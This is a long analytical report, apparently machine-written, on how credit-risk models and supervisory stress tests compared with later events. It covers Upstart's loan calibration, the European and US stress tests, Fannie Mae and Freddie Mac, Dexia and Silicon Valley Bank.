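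The replay also applies the same multiplier to every borrower. In November 2025, Upstart's finance chief said the index was only about 1.2 or 1.3 for subprime borrowers and quite a bit higher for people with credit scores in the low to mid 700s (Upstart's *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025)). If economic conditions affect normally safe borrowers more, a lender that scales up every prediction equally will charge riskier borrowers too much and safer ones too little.

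### Whether a lender could have known the average

The lender in the replay has the correct long-run average, which a real lender would have had to estimate in 2021 from a short record. If it had five years of data, three of them normal and two with government support, the plain mean would be (3 × 14.3% + 2 × 10%) ÷ 5, or 12.6%, and actual defaults would be 1.7 times that.

If the lender adjusts for bad years missing from its data, as the European rules require, and uses the same assumptions as in the earlier example, its default estimate rises to 15.1%. Actual defaults are then 1.4 times the estimate. So the adjustment helps, and it does not require anyone to foresee inflation.

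Economic indicators made 2020 look like a bad year. US unemployment reached nearly 15% that April, the highest rate since the Second World War. A lender that followed the rules and compared its defaults with economic indicators could have concluded that its record already included a severe recession, that its borrowers had come through it well, and that the average needed no adjustment. Avoiding this mistake required asking why defaults had fallen while unemployment soared, and then treating the stimulus as a one-off.

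### The Federal Reserve's recessions

A lender could instead have tested its loans against the severe scenarios the Fed published in February 2021 and February 2022. Only the first was available when Upstart's 2021 loans were made.

| | 2021 scenario | 2022 scenario | Events of 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unemployment | up 4 points to 10.75% | up 5.75 points to 10% | fell from 4.0% to 3.5% |
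| Interest rate on 3-month government debt | near zero | near zero | rose from near zero to over 4% |
| Share prices | down 55% | down 55% | down about 19% |

In both scenarios, demand collapses, people lose their jobs, and the Fed keeps rates low. In 2022 unemployment was low, inflation peaked at about 9%, and the Fed raised rates faster than it had in decades.

The scenarios could still have been useful if they implied large enough losses. The table below applies the invented figure from the earlier credit card example to the 2021 loans, multiplying a borrower's odds of default by 1.15 for each extra point of unemployment. The last column uses the actual change in unemployment, a fall of 2.3 points between June 2021 and June 2022.

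| Starting default rate | 2021 scenario | 2022 scenario | Actual unemployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% (current conditions) | 16.3% | 19.9% | 7.5% |
| 14.3% (long-run average) | 22.6% | 27.1% | 10.8% |

The replay's actual default rate is 21.4%. Neither scenario is severe enough to reach that rate for a lender that starts from current conditions, because the stimulus has already lowered its starting rate and the model uses that lower rate as its baseline. Both are severe enough for a lender that starts from the long-run average, although the 27.1% figure is probably somewhat too high because unemployment was already below average when the 2022 scenario began. For these loans, the choice of starting rate mattered at least as much as the choice between the two scenarios.

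With the right starting rate, a scenario that got the cause of the defaults wrong could still have led a lender to set aside enough money, but it would have been little use as a forecast. A lender that fed the true path of unemployment into this model would have lowered its prediction to 7.5%, about a third of what happened. The weakness was in the assumed link between unemployment and default, so a better unemployment forecast would not have helped.

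A model that also used household savings and inflation might have done better, since Upstart reports that its index is highly correlated with both. But the analyst would have had to estimate their effects before 2022, using data from decades when US inflation was mostly low.

A scenario that assumes the wrong cause also omits losses unrelated to defaults. If a pool of fixed-rate loans is repaid in about a year and a half on average, a four-percentage-point rise in interest rates reduces its market value by roughly 6%. A scenario with rates near zero does not include that loss. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 involved the same kind of loss on a much larger scale.

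### Working backward from failure

A reverse stress test would have started from a bad outcome, such as investors earning nothing on their loans. At an interest rate of 15%, the return in the replay reaches zero when 20% of borrowers default. That is twice the expected rate but only 1.4 times the long-run average, so it is less remote than it first sounds.

A less extreme scenario, in which the multiplier returns to 1.0, is more revealing because it requires only the end of a government program that everyone knew was temporary, not a recession. In that scenario, 14.3% of borrowers default and the return drops from 7.5% to 4.3%. Upstart's own estimate of the return on its loans from the second half of 2021 was even lower, at about 3.4%.

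For Upstart itself, failure meant losing its funding. Funders would stop buying its loans once the returns no longer justified the risk, which could happen through two ordinary events. If defaults returned to normal, the return would fall to 4.3%. If interest rates on government debt also rose to 4%, investors would earn only 0.3 percentage points a year extra for lending to people who might not repay.

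Chiaverini, the analyst who downgraded Upstart's shares in March 2022, warned that rising delinquencies could reduce buyers' demand for the company's loans, according to S&P Global.

This chain is easier to construct now than it would have been in mid-2021, when rates were near zero and few forecasters expected them to pass 4% within eighteen months. But someone running a reverse stress test can ask what would make funders leave without forecasting rates, and "better returns elsewhere" is one of the first answers most people would give. Upstart's managers might still not have acted on it, because the obvious remedy was to pay funders for long-term commitments, and in 2021 the company was already being offered more money than it could easily lend.

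### What the buffers absorbed

In the replay, a bank would have survived even with the wrong PD. For a pool with a PD of 10%, the Basel formula gives a stressed default rate of 23.4%, above the 21.4% that occurs. The bank would have had 6.0% of the amount lent to cover expected losses and another 8.1% in capital, a total of 14.1%, against actual losses of 12.9%. At the index's peak of 1.68, however, 24% of borrowers would have defaulted, and losses of 14.4% would have slightly exceeded that total. With a through-the-cycle PD of 14.3%, the bank would have had 17.8%, enough to cover those losses.

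The choice of PD also affects what the bank would have concluded from the 2022 losses. According to the formula, a pool with an average default rate of 10% reaches 21.4% about once in 320 years, while a pool with an average of 14.3% reaches it about once in 20. A risk manager using the 10% average would probably have attributed 2022 to extraordinary bad luck, whereas with the 14.3% average it looks like an ordinary bad recession.

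Most of the actual buffers were in the securitizations, and their results were mixed. In Upstart's 2022-1 pool, the initial protection was 2.3 times the rating agency's first loss forecast for Class A, 1.5 times for Class B and 0.65 times for Class C, not counting the excess interest that borrowers paid. Class B's protection was too thin to keep its rating, whereas two of the 2021 pools repaid every class in full. Thicker buffers protected investors when forecasts were wrong, but the buffers were set as multiples of those forecasts. If the agency had divided its first forecast by 0.7 to remove the effect of the stimulus, the same 1.5 multiple would have given Class B about 31% protection instead of 22%.

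Interest is also a large buffer against losses on consumer loans. Upstart's *Q4 and Full Year 2024 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) reports that less than 1% of the quarterly vintages held by its lending partners lost principal, even in the worst of the period. That is good evidence that the banks and credit unions recovered their principal. This is a weak test, though, because a loan can pass it while earning far less than its target, and these lenders mostly held the safer grades.

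Upstart had almost no buffer against losing its funders but has since built one. According to Upstart's *2023 Annual Report* (2024), the share of its loan volume funded by committed capital rose from zero at the start of 2023 to 49% in the fourth quarter. The company wants enough commitments to stay cash flow positive through future market cycles. Its *2024 Annual Report* reports that committed capital and other co-investment partnerships account for more than half of funding. No severe loss of confidence has tested these agreements yet.

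### Upstart's own replay

In August 2022, Upstart argued that the essential test of a credit model is whether it separates high-risk from low-risk borrowers, and that investors should distinguish the effects of the economy from flaws in the model. Six months later, after a bad second half of the year, Upstart (2023) named calibration as its first priority. It built new tools to adjust predictions to the economy, and in early 2025 it published the results of backtesting them on its real data from the earlier period.

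In its 2024 shareholder letter, Upstart reports that the new tools could have avoided 55% of the *excess* loan defaults and restored full calibration 12 months sooner. The company does not define "excess", but it describes calibration as the gap between predicted and actual defaults, so the word most likely means defaults above the predicted number. On that reading, total defaults would fall by less than 55%. In the illustrative replay, 1,000 loans produce 214 defaults when the lender expected 100. Avoiding 55% of the 114 excess defaults leaves 151, which is 29% fewer defaults in total but still about 50% more than predicted.

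By coincidence, that is the same ratio of actual to expected defaults as for the lender that used the long-run average. Upstart's tools need data from the first bad months, so loans made before those months still carry the old price. The long-run average helps on every loan from the first day, but it also makes loans more expensive throughout the good years.

The tools may well achieve less than 55% in the next episode. Upstart designed them after this one, and a method built to fix a known failure usually looks good when tested on that failure. A fairer test would apply the finished tools, unchanged, to a later shock. The company also hasn't published which vintages it included, or how many of the avoided defaults came from rejecting applicants and how many from raising the predicted risk of default. That breakdown matters because borrowers who pay a higher rate can still default, even though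 the lender has planned for it.

Even if the backtest is accurate, 45% of the excess defaults would still have occurred. A method that only reacts to new data probably could not have prevented some of these, because a model can't learn from missed payments until borrowers miss them.

### The opposite error in 2025

Upstart's tools got their first well-documented live test in the summer of 2025, and this time they were too cautious. The macro index rose by almost 0.2 over the third quarter and then fell back. Upstart's model responded by approving fewer applicants, charging higher rates and offering smaller loans. On the Upstart call that November, executives said the share of applications that turned into loans had fallen from 23.9% to 20.6% in one quarter, while applications had risen by more than 30%.

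Upstart made 428,056 loans that quarter. If applications had become loans at the previous quarter's rate, it would have made about 497,000. At the average loan size of $6,670, the difference is around $460 million of lending, though a different mix of applicants may explain part of it. This is roughly the amount by which new loans fell short of analysts' expectations. American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025) reports $2.9 billion of new loans, compared with the $3.3 billion analysts had expected, and a 14.8% fall in the share price.

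The company's accounts of what went wrong do not entirely agree. Upstart (2025) said in its press release that the platform was "performing exactly as designed". On the call, Girouard said the model was "maybe overreacting" but that this was better than underreacting. Paul Gu, then the chief technology officer, gave the most useful explanation. He said that Upstart's borrowers are a small sample of the whole economy, so the index moves partly by chance, and the model had been following some of that noise. His team had since found ways to cut the measurement error by about half.

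Noise in Upstart's sample did not account for all of it. Borrowers were repaying early, which reduces the interest a loan earns and so raises the rate a lender has to charge. Losses also rose briefly across the industry. KBRA's *U.S. Marketplace Consumer Loan ABS Index* (2025) shows that annualized losses on securitized consumer loans from online lenders rose by one percentage point in September and fell by 1.24 points in October. But American Banker reported that John Hecht, an analyst at Jefferies, found Upstart's explanation confusing and at odds with the overall market.

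The caution may yet prove worthwhile. Girouard declined to call the episode a false alarm, and the index had risen back to 1.53 by November 2026. Borrowers who took out loans in the summer of 2025 are still repaying them under those conditions.

### Fast recalibration and stable averages

The errors of 2021 and 2025 pull in opposite directions. A common way to update an estimate is

new estimate = α × latest reading + (1 − α) × previous estimate

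where α is between 0 and 1. A high α makes the estimate follow the latest data closely. After a sudden, lasting change, the share of the gap that remains after n updates is (1 − α)ⁿ. If the errors in the readings are independent, the typical error they leave in the estimate is √(α / (2 − α)) times the error in a single reading.

With monthly updates and α = 0.5, only 12.5% of the gap remains after three months, but 58% of the noise gets through. With α = 0.1, 23% of the noise gets through, but the lender needs about 20 months to close the gap as much. A long-run average is even slower. No α is best for both years, because the lender can't tell in the first month whether a jump will last.

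Better data improve both sides of the trade-off, so Gu's reduction in measurement error matters. The index's revisions show how large that error can be. Upstart (2026) cut the March 2026 value from 1.42 to 1.37 a month after first publishing it, which lowered estimated defaults by more than 3%. In July, Upstart stopped updating readings with later payment data, which makes the series easier to cite but keeps outsiders from seeing how far off the first estimates were.

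The numbers give some support to Girouard's view that overreaction is the better mistake. Overreacting reduced Upstart's lending by perhaps half a billion dollars in one quarter, and the company still made a profit of $32 million. Underreacting in 2021 left investors well short of their targets on most of a year's loans, and many stopped buying. However, Upstart's results don't include the harm to applicants whom the model wrongly rejects.

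A lender could combine the two methods by using the higher of the current default estimate and the long-run average. In the replay, it would have used 14.3% in 2021 and moved toward 21.4% as defaults rose. This resembles the European rules, which make it harder for banks to lower an average than to raise it. The lender would lose business to less cautious competitors in every good year, and it would still have underestimated defaults in the first months of 2022, but by less.

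### An index that has not come down

All of this assumes that default rates have a long-run average to return to. Upstart's index has been above 1.0 since February 2022 and is still around 1.5 in late 2026. Borrowers have been defaulting at well above the supposed normal rate for more than four years, with low unemployment and no recession. That looks more like a new level than a bad phase of a cycle, so an average that includes the years before 2022 may no longer describe a level that defaults will return to.

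If so, the methods rank in the opposite order. A lender that priced its loans at the old average of 14.3% would have done better than its competitors in 2021, then had defaults 50% above its predictions year after year. Lenders that recalibrated quickly would have been fine. Upstart's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives some evidence of this. The eight quarterly vintages before the last quarter of 2025 returned an average of 7.09 percentage points more than US government debt, and each beat it by at least 6.23 points, even though the index was high throughout.

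Upstart's record is also so short and unusual that 1.0 may never have been normal. Suppose the index averaged 0.9 in the five years before 2022 and 1.45 in the five years after. Basel rules would let a bank average all ten years, which gives about 1.18, or only the latest five, the minimum allowed, which gives 1.45.

KBRA's *U.S. Marketplace Consumer Loan ABS Index* (2026) shows losses and late payments improving since 2024, with annualized losses in July 2026 down 1.24 percentage points from a year earlier. Losses can fall while the Upstart index is high, because lenders can choose safer borrowers, whereas Upstart tries to measure how risky the same borrowers have become. Data on other lenders' loans therefore do not settle whether the Upstart index is right.

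Capital gives a lender some time to discover that losses have risen. In the replay, a permanent multiplier of 1.5 adds annual losses equal to 4.3% of lending beyond what a lender using the old average expects. If the lender did not raise its prices, its capital of 9.3% of lending would last a little over two years.

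## How supervisory stress tests compared with later events

A stress test forecasts losses for a scenario that almost never occurs, so nobody can check the forecast directly, as a lender can check its predicted defaults. When a bank fails after passing, the error can lie in any of three places. For the small bank in the earlier example, they would look like this:

- Scenario error: interest rates rise when the supervisor assumed they would fall, or unemployment reaches 13% instead of 10%.
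- Loss model error: the economy follows the scenario exactly, but the bank loses 15% on its business loans instead of the projected 9%.
- Omitted channel: the loans perform as projected, but depositors leave and the bank has to sell its bonds at a loss. Other examples are fire sales, in which forced selling lowers prices for everyone, and contagion from one failing bank to the next.

A harsher scenario corrects the first error and can partly offset the second. It helps much less with the third, because a bank can run out of cash while it still has capital.

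### The European backtest

The best evidence in favor of supervisory tests comes from *Back-testing European stress tests* (Camara, Pessarossi and Philippon, 2017), which scores a test whose scenario never happened. In the 2014 EU test, 123 banks projected their losses on company and consumer loans for three years, under a baseline and an adverse scenario. Each bank reported projections for up to ten countries, and every country had its own economic path. This produced almost 6,000 projected loss rates, each paired with assumed economic conditions. From these pairs, the paper estimates how strongly each bank's projections responded to the economy, and then what the bank would have projected for the conditions that actually followed.

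They first combined growth, inflation and the change in unemployment into one index, y, which is high when the economy does well. For each type of loan they then fitted

log(l / (1 − l)) = α_i + β_i · θ_j · y

Here l is the projected loss rate, α_i is the usual level of losses at bank i, θ_j measures how sensitive loans in country j are to the economy, and β_i adjusts that sensitivity for the bank. This equation explained about half the variation in the projections. The researchers then used the actual values of y for 2014 and 2015 to predict losses, added these up across countries, and compared each bank's total with the provisions for bad loans in its accounts.

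The banks' baseline projections alone explained 29% of the variation in actual loss rates, and adding the recovered sensitivities raised this to 58%. In a stricter test, the model explained 43% of the variation in how far actual losses departed from the baseline in 2014, and 21% in 2015. Share price movements were also consistent with the model. When economic news implied extra losses equal to 1% of a bank's capital, its shares fell by about 0.3% that day, after adjusting for the overall market.

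The projections contained information about which banks a weaker economy would hurt, but were less reliable about how much. In 2014, actual departures from the baseline were about 1.4 times as large as predicted. Over 2013 to 2015, the model described a typical bank well but missed the worst ones, which stress tests are meant to find. The median predicted loss rate was 0.49% against an actual 0.52%, but the predicted mean was 0.75% against an actual 1.15%, and the highest predicted rate was 5.1% against an actual 25.4%.

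The backtest was also easy, because European growth in 2014 and 2015 was slightly better than the baseline. It mostly shows that the projections responded sensibly to small departures from normal conditions. Camara and colleagues also had to leave out 32 banks that had received state support after 2008, because these banks followed different rules in the test.

The errors varied by country. Compared with the average bank, Italian banks lost 0.79 percentage points more of their loans than predicted and Spanish banks 0.31 points more, while German, French and British banks lost less than predicted. Losses exceeded predictions by more in countries whose banking systems were already weak. These countries' scenarios were no milder than other countries', so lenient scenarios don't explain the pattern. The researchers also found no sign that the projections favored large or state-owned banks. The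 remaining explanation is the banks' own loss projections. Banks with weak loans had the most to gain from optimistic projections, and their supervisors may have had reasons to accept them. Part of the Italian excess could also be old losses that banks recognized only after the European Central Bank reviewed their loan books.

When the researchers applied the same method to the 2011 test, it explained only 7% of the variation in departures from the baseline, and the baseline was too optimistic. They attribute the improvement by 2014 to stricter central checks and to the rescue funds Europe had since set up, which made it safer to report bad news. That fits the American experience of 2009. But the 2011 data were also coarser, with one loss rate per type of loan for the whole bank instead of one for each country. The euro area was also in crisis in 2011 and 2012 but recovering in 2014 and 2015.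 With only one test from each period, nobody can tell how much of the difference came from better testing rather than easier years.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

The clearest failure of a supervisory stress test on record involved Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy or guarantee US home loans. From 2002 their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), required them to hold enough capital to survive ten years of falling house prices and large moves in interest rates, plus 30% for other risks. Three economists, including Joseph Stiglitz, concluded that a company meeting this standard had "effectively zero" risk of insolvency. Both companies reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters in which it applied. By mid-2008 they owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of mortgages. The government took them over that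 September, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, tested the loss model separately from the scenario. They took OFHEO's published equations for 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three quarters of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's business, and entered the house prices and interest rates that actually occurred. Even with these inputs, the model predicted that about 0.5% of the loans would default within two years. The true figure was about 2% at the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008.

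OFHEO had estimated its equations from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated them. In the older data, a borrower who had financed over 90% of a home's value was about four times as likely to default as one who had financed less than 60%. By the end of 2008, the ratio in recent data was 16. This was a regime change as this report uses the term, because a relation the model depended on had changed. Re-estimating the same equations every quarter on the latest seven years of data cut the error after 2006 by about half, though the predictions still rose late. Adding local unemployment and more localized house prices brought short-term forecasts close to the actual surge in defaults, then somewhat above it. Adding borrowers' credit scores and missing income documents, which many people blame for the crisis, made little difference for these loans.

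OFHEO's scenario was also too mild. It copied house prices in four south-central states from 1984 to 1993, which fell 11% from peak to trough, whereas national prices fell 18% after 2006. Prices in the scenario rose by about 2% over the first ten quarters, when new loans are most likely to default.

Frame and colleagues then calculated when each version of the test would first have shown losses on these mortgages above the legal minimum capital of 0.45%:

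| Loss model | OFHEO's house prices | Actual house prices after 2006 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Q3 2008 | Q4 2007 |
| Re-estimated every quarter | Q4 2007 | Almost a year earlier |
| Re-estimated, with added variables | Q2 2007 | By Q3 2006 |

The original test gave a warning in the quarter of the takeover. Correcting the scenario alone would have brought the warning forward by three quarters, correcting the model alone by up to five, and correcting both by at least eight. Neither error alone explains the failure. The bottom right cell also relies on hindsight, since a regulator in 2006 could not have based a scenario on a housing bust that had barely begun.

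Even the best version of the test gave no warning before 2006, because it covered only loans the companies already had. More than half of their mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. Taken literally, the improved test implied that the companies could have gone through the same housing bust two years earlier with no capital, which the researchers find implausible. Government auditors had advised OFHEO in 2002 to leave out future loans because any assumption about them would be speculative. Any such assumption is speculative, including the assumption that a growing lender will make no more loans.

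Frame and colleagues suggest that OFHEO left the model unchanged for so long partly because of the law. The law required OFHEO to publish the complete model, including its parameters, so any material change meant a long administrative process.

### Why tests of whole banking systems missed 2008

Other authorities, like OFHEO, saw little danger. On August 19, 2008, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) published an assessment of Iceland in which stress tests suggested that the banking system was resilient. Iceland's three largest banks collapsed that October. Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis wrote in *Stress-testing macro stress testing* (2012) that they knew of no system-wide stress test that had identified the vulnerabilities building up before the crisis.

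In *Macro stress tests and crises*, Alfaro and Drehmann studied 43 banking crises in 30 countries since 1974 to try to find out which part of stress tests goes wrong. For each crisis, they built a very simple model that predicts economic growth from its own past, using only data available before the crisis. As a stress scenario, they took the model's worst forecast error up to that point and applied it a year before the crisis. They then compared the resulting fall in growth with the actual fall.

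The scenario was too mild in 67% of cases, including all 11 crises that began in 2007 or 2008. It was severe enough in 64% of cases where growth had been weak for three years, but in only 17% where growth had been strong. A supervisor who looks for a "severe but plausible" event in recent data will find only a mild one if recent years were good.

The relation between past and present growth also broke down around 28 of the 43 crises. This probably overstates how often such relations break, because the researchers counted a break if any four consecutive quarters in a window of about three years looked unusual at a loose statistical threshold. Their model had only one variable, so it provides little direct evidence about loan losses. Still, a full stress test can contain hundreds of equations, and its result can be wrong if a few important ones break down.

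Alfaro and Drehmann found that weak or unstable economic conditions preceded only a little over half of the crises they studied. In the rest, the economy looked sound until the banks were already in trouble. Stress tests start with a shock to the economy, which then damages the banks, so they can't reproduce those cases however severe the shock is.

Borio and colleagues give three reasons why the models make the system look safe. First, the models leave out the feedback between banks and the economy. When banks lose money they lend less, borrowers go bankrupt, and the banks lose more. Second, most models are close to linear, so doubling the shock roughly doubles the damage, whereas in a real crisis depositors may do nothing for a long time and then all leave at once. Third, late in a boom, profits are high, defaults are low and house prices make every loan look well secured, so a tester starts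 from the best figures when the risk is greatest.

Borio and colleagues illustrate the loss model problem with securities backed by pools of loans. These were fairly new before 2008, so banks commonly assumed that they would behave like company bonds with the same credit rating. Borio and colleagues ran a test on this assumption as of February 2007. Defaults in each rating class rose to the worst level ever recorded for company bonds, essentially that of the Great Depression, and the bonds that did not default fell in price by three times their worst annual loss since 1990. Even under these severe assumptions, the test underestimated the actual price falls in every rating class except the top one, because it based its losses on company bonds, a different product.

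In their view, stress tests are more useful once a crisis has begun. By then everyone can see where the losses are, the starting figures are already bad, and bankers take a severe scenario seriously. The American test of 2009 fits this description. Alfaro and Drehmann's results for weak and strong economies are consistent with this view.

### The Irish banks and Dexia

A stress test run during a crisis can still fail to identify weak banks, as Europe's 2010 test did. In July of that year, European supervisors published results for 91 banks. Seven failed, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed. That November, Ireland accepted an €85 billion rescue program, largely because of its banks. In March 2011 the Irish central bank, using outside consultants and a stricter test, concluded that the same two banks needed another €18.5 billion, more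 than five times the total shortfall in the 2010 test.

Part of the gap came from the second test's higher pass mark and longer horizon. Most of the rest was probably error in the loss models. The banks had lent heavily to property developers, and in 2010 they and their supervisors still valued many of those loans too generously, so even a correct scenario would have given a wrong result. The 2010 test also left out Anglo Irish Bank, which had made some of the worst loans and was already in state hands. Nor did it account for the steady withdrawal of deposits and other funding that made the Irish banks dependent on central bank loans that autumn.

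The EU stress test of July 2011 covered 90 banks. Twenty fell below the 5% pass mark based on their capital at the end of 2010, but only eight did after including capital raised by April 2011. Dexia, a French-Belgian bank that lent to local governments, finished the adverse scenario with a capital ratio of 10.4%. Less than three months later, the French, Belgian and Luxembourg governments had to break it up.

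Dexia funded long-term loans and bonds with short-term borrowing. In the summer of 2011 its lenders, worried about its large holdings of Greek, Italian and other government bonds, stopped renewing their loans. The European stress test scenario included no government default. This was an error, though a politically convenient one, since a European authority could hardly publish a forecast that a member state would default. But Dexia failed because its funding ran out, and the test measured only capital.

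A high capital ratio could mislead in another way. In *Testing Macroprudential Stress Tests*, Acharya, Engle and Pierret compared official US and European tests with their own estimates based on market prices. The projected losses agreed fairly well, but the resulting capital requirements differed, which the researchers attribute to regulatory risk weights. Government bonds add little or nothing to risk-weighted assets, so a bank that holds many of them has a high ratio even if investors no longer trust the governments that issued them. Supervisors can therefore project losses reasonably well and still misjudge a bank, because the ratio they compare with the pass mark is a poor measure of its strength.

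### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put most of the new deposits into long-term bonds. In 2022 interest rates rose, the bonds lost value, and start-ups began to draw down their accounts. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss and wanted to raise capital. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review of the failure, customers withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw more than $100 billion the day after. The two amounts together were about 85% of the bank's deposits. Regulators closed the bank on March 10.

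People often cite this as a failed stress test, but the bank had never taken a supervisory one. The Federal Reserve sets out what did apply:

| Test | Silicon Valley Bank's position |
| --- | --- |
| Annual stress test run by the bank itself | Required from 2014 to 2018, then dropped after Congress relaxed the rules |
| Supervisory stress test | First one due in 2024; under the earlier rules, 2020 and every year after |
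| Quarterly liquidity stress test run by the bank itself | Required from the third quarter of 2022; the bank failed it repeatedly |

Testing Silicon Valley Bank earlier might have made little difference. The Fed's 2022 scenario assumed very low interest rates on government debt, so the bank's bonds would have gained value. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* adds that the Fed had cut the number of scenarios after the 2018 law, which made it less likely that any would include rising rates.

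Francisco Covas of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, argued that a scenario with rising rates might not have raised the bank's capital requirement, because higher rates would also have increased its projected interest income. In *Stress Testing*, his testimony to Congress, Feldberg (2024) thought Covas had a point. In the first half of 2022 the bank's own managers also expected to earn more interest as rates rose, but by October they were projecting a decline for the fourth quarter. The projected extra income depended on the assumption that depositors would leave their money in the bank at low rates, and a run is the extreme case of that assumption failing.

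Capital ratios had the same weakness. At the end of 2022 the bank's CET1 ratio was a healthy 12.1%, and counting losses on the bonds it had classed as available for sale would have lowered it only to 10.4%. But the bank also had about $15 billion of unrealized losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, more than its entire CET1 capital of $13.7 billion. Under accounting rules, it could leave these losses out of the ratio as long as it did not have to sell the bonds, so the ratio was accurate only if there was no run.

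A much simpler calculation would have flagged the bank. A Basel standard that US regulators never adopted classifies a bank as an outlier if a set rise or fall in rates would reduce the economic value of its equity by more than 15% of its core capital. Feldberg reports that, by the bank's own published figures, a rise of two percentage points would have cut that value by 22% in 2020 and 35% in 2021. These percentages use a slightly different base from the threshold, but the 2021 figure is so far above 15% that the difference matters little. The calculation is an ordinary sensitivity analysis with one variable and requires no view on whether rates will rise.

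Silicon Valley Bank's own tests also correctly showed a liquidity shortfall. Managers responded by switching to less conservative assumptions and slowly arranging more emergency borrowing. Supervisors accepted that the shortfall was an "operational" matter. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) later recommended guidance on weighing forward-looking risks alongside current financial indicators.

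Acting on these warnings in late 2022 probably would not have been enough. The strictest liquidity rule that would have applied to the bank under the earlier regulations was designed for a 30-day drain. In February 2023 the bank would have fallen about $14 billion short of that rule's requirement, roughly a third of what depositors withdrew on the first day of the run. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, another chapter of the review, finds that its analysts had identified rising rates, bond losses and pressure on funding, but had not considered a rapid run. They had little reason to expect one from past experience, since Washington Mutual lost an estimated $19 billion over 16 days when it failed in 2008.

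### The pandemic

In one respect, 2020 looks like a real-world trial of supervisory stress testing. The Fed published its annual scenario in February, and within weeks the economy was shrinking faster than in the scenario.

| | Fed scenario, February 2020 | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peak unemployment | 10%, in the third quarter of 2021 | Nearly 15%, in April 2020 |
| Fall in output, peak to trough | 8.5% | About 9% |
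| Fall in share prices | 50% | 34%, recovered by August |
| House prices | down 28% | up about 10% during 2020 |

For this scenario, the Fed projected that 33 large banks would lose about 6.3% of their loans over nine quarters. US banks as a whole wrote off about 0.75% of theirs over 2020 and 2021. In June 2020, the Fed also projected losses for three harsher paths, with unemployment peaking between 15.6% and 19.5%. Projected loan losses rose from $433 billion in the original scenario to between $560 billion and $700 billion on these paths, far more than banks actually lost.

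The models projected eight times the losses that occurred, but the Fed's June calculations left out most of the public support for borrowers and markets. Stimulus and forbearance changed how unemployment affected borrowers, and small firms received government-backed loans that most never had to repay. The Fed also bought government bonds on a huge scale when that market seized up in March, which stopped fire sales before they could spread. Nobody knows what banks would have lost without this support, so the accuracy of the loss models can't be judged.

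The banks' loan losses that year were too small to show whether they had enough capital, although their capital ratios rose and some bankers said the year proved that they did. A bank that loses less than 1% of its loans would survive with far less capital than these banks had. It is also unfair to blame the models for not predicting government programs that Congress had not yet passed.

If governments now step in whenever a recession is deep enough, losses in severe recessions will usually be smaller than stress tests project if they assume no government support. Supervisors could include support in the scenario, but banks would then hold less capital and need the support more. Leaving it out is sounder for setting capital buffers, but the most severe recessions will then rarely provide a clean check of the models.

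### How few trials there have been

The cases involve hundreds of banks but only about four separate shocks: the housing bust and financial crisis, the euro area's debt crisis, the pandemic, and the rise in interest rates after 2021. Government support obscured how well banks could have withstood the pandemic, and the most prominent bank to fail after rates rose had not taken the supervisory test. That leaves two shocks in which institutions passed an official test and then suffered severe losses. A method that warned of half of all crises would miss two in a row a quarter of the time, so these misses alone can't show that the method is useless. They do show that economists were overconfident in 2002 when they put the risk at effectively zero.

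The good evidence is also thin, because the European backtest's 180 observations come from only two consecutive years. They cover 28 national economies, so they vary more than two years of data from one country would. But those economies shared a currency area, a central bank or at least a trading bloc, and there was no Europe-wide recession in either year.

The harsher scenario in the American test of 2009 came closest to what later happened. Unemployment averaged 9.3% in 2009 and 9.6% in 2010, against 8.9% and 10.3% in the scenario. US banks wrote off roughly 5% of their loans over the two years, while supervisors had projected 9.1% for the 19 largest. The loss models may have been too pessimistic, but it is hard to tell because house prices fell much less than in the scenario, the Fed and the Treasury were supporting the economy, and banks wrote off some of the bad loans only later.

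The list of cases is also biased against the tests, because researchers study the banks that failed. Suppose a supervisor tells a bank to raise $2 billion, and three years after raising it the bank gets through a recession with $1 billion to spare. The test saved the bank, but it looks like any other survivor. To count such cases, researchers would have to estimate which surviving banks would have failed with their original capital. This is possible in principle, since supervisors publish each bank's starting capital and projected losses, but it requires a recession in which banks take heavy losses without a rescue.

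Supervisors have kept changing the tests. OFHEO's frozen model, the European exercises of 2010 and 2011 and the Fed's current test differ in who runs the models, how often they are updated and whether public money is available to cover capital shortfalls. A failure of OFHEO's model is therefore weak evidence about the Fed's test, except where the two share a feature. All three tests have a measure of capital as their main result, but Dexia and Silicon Valley Bank failed when they lost their funding.

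## Why repeated stress tests become less informative

A supervisor can improve a stress test each year by collecting better data and correcting old mistakes. But banks also learn from each round, and after several years they know roughly which loans and models produce a good result. The supervisor also builds up a history of reassuring announcements that a bad result would contradict.

Interest in the US stress test results faded quickly. Tarullo (2024), in *Reconsidering the Regulatory Uses of Stress Testing*, recalls that CNBC used to run a countdown clock before their release, but that by 2014 the results attracted much less attention. Tarullo, who oversaw bank supervision at the Federal Reserve from 2009 to 2017, also cites research that found market prices still reacted to the results in calmer years, though less than in 2009.

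A bank that keeps the same loans should get about the same stress test result each year, and one that doubles its capital should pass more easily. Predictable results become a problem when a bank would get the same result even if it had become riskier.

### How European banks' loss models changed

In the EU test, banks run their own loss models, so a bank can lower its projected losses either by making safer loans or by changing its model. In *Modeling Your Stress Away*, Niepmann and Stebunovs separated these two effects for 50 banks that took both the 2014 and 2016 tests. They used the method of Camara and colleagues to estimate each bank's loss model for each test, then applied one year's models to the other year's loans and adverse scenario.

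| | 2014 loans and scenario | 2016 loans and scenario |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 loss models | €254 billion | €237 billion |
| 2016 loss models | €387 billion | €179 billion |

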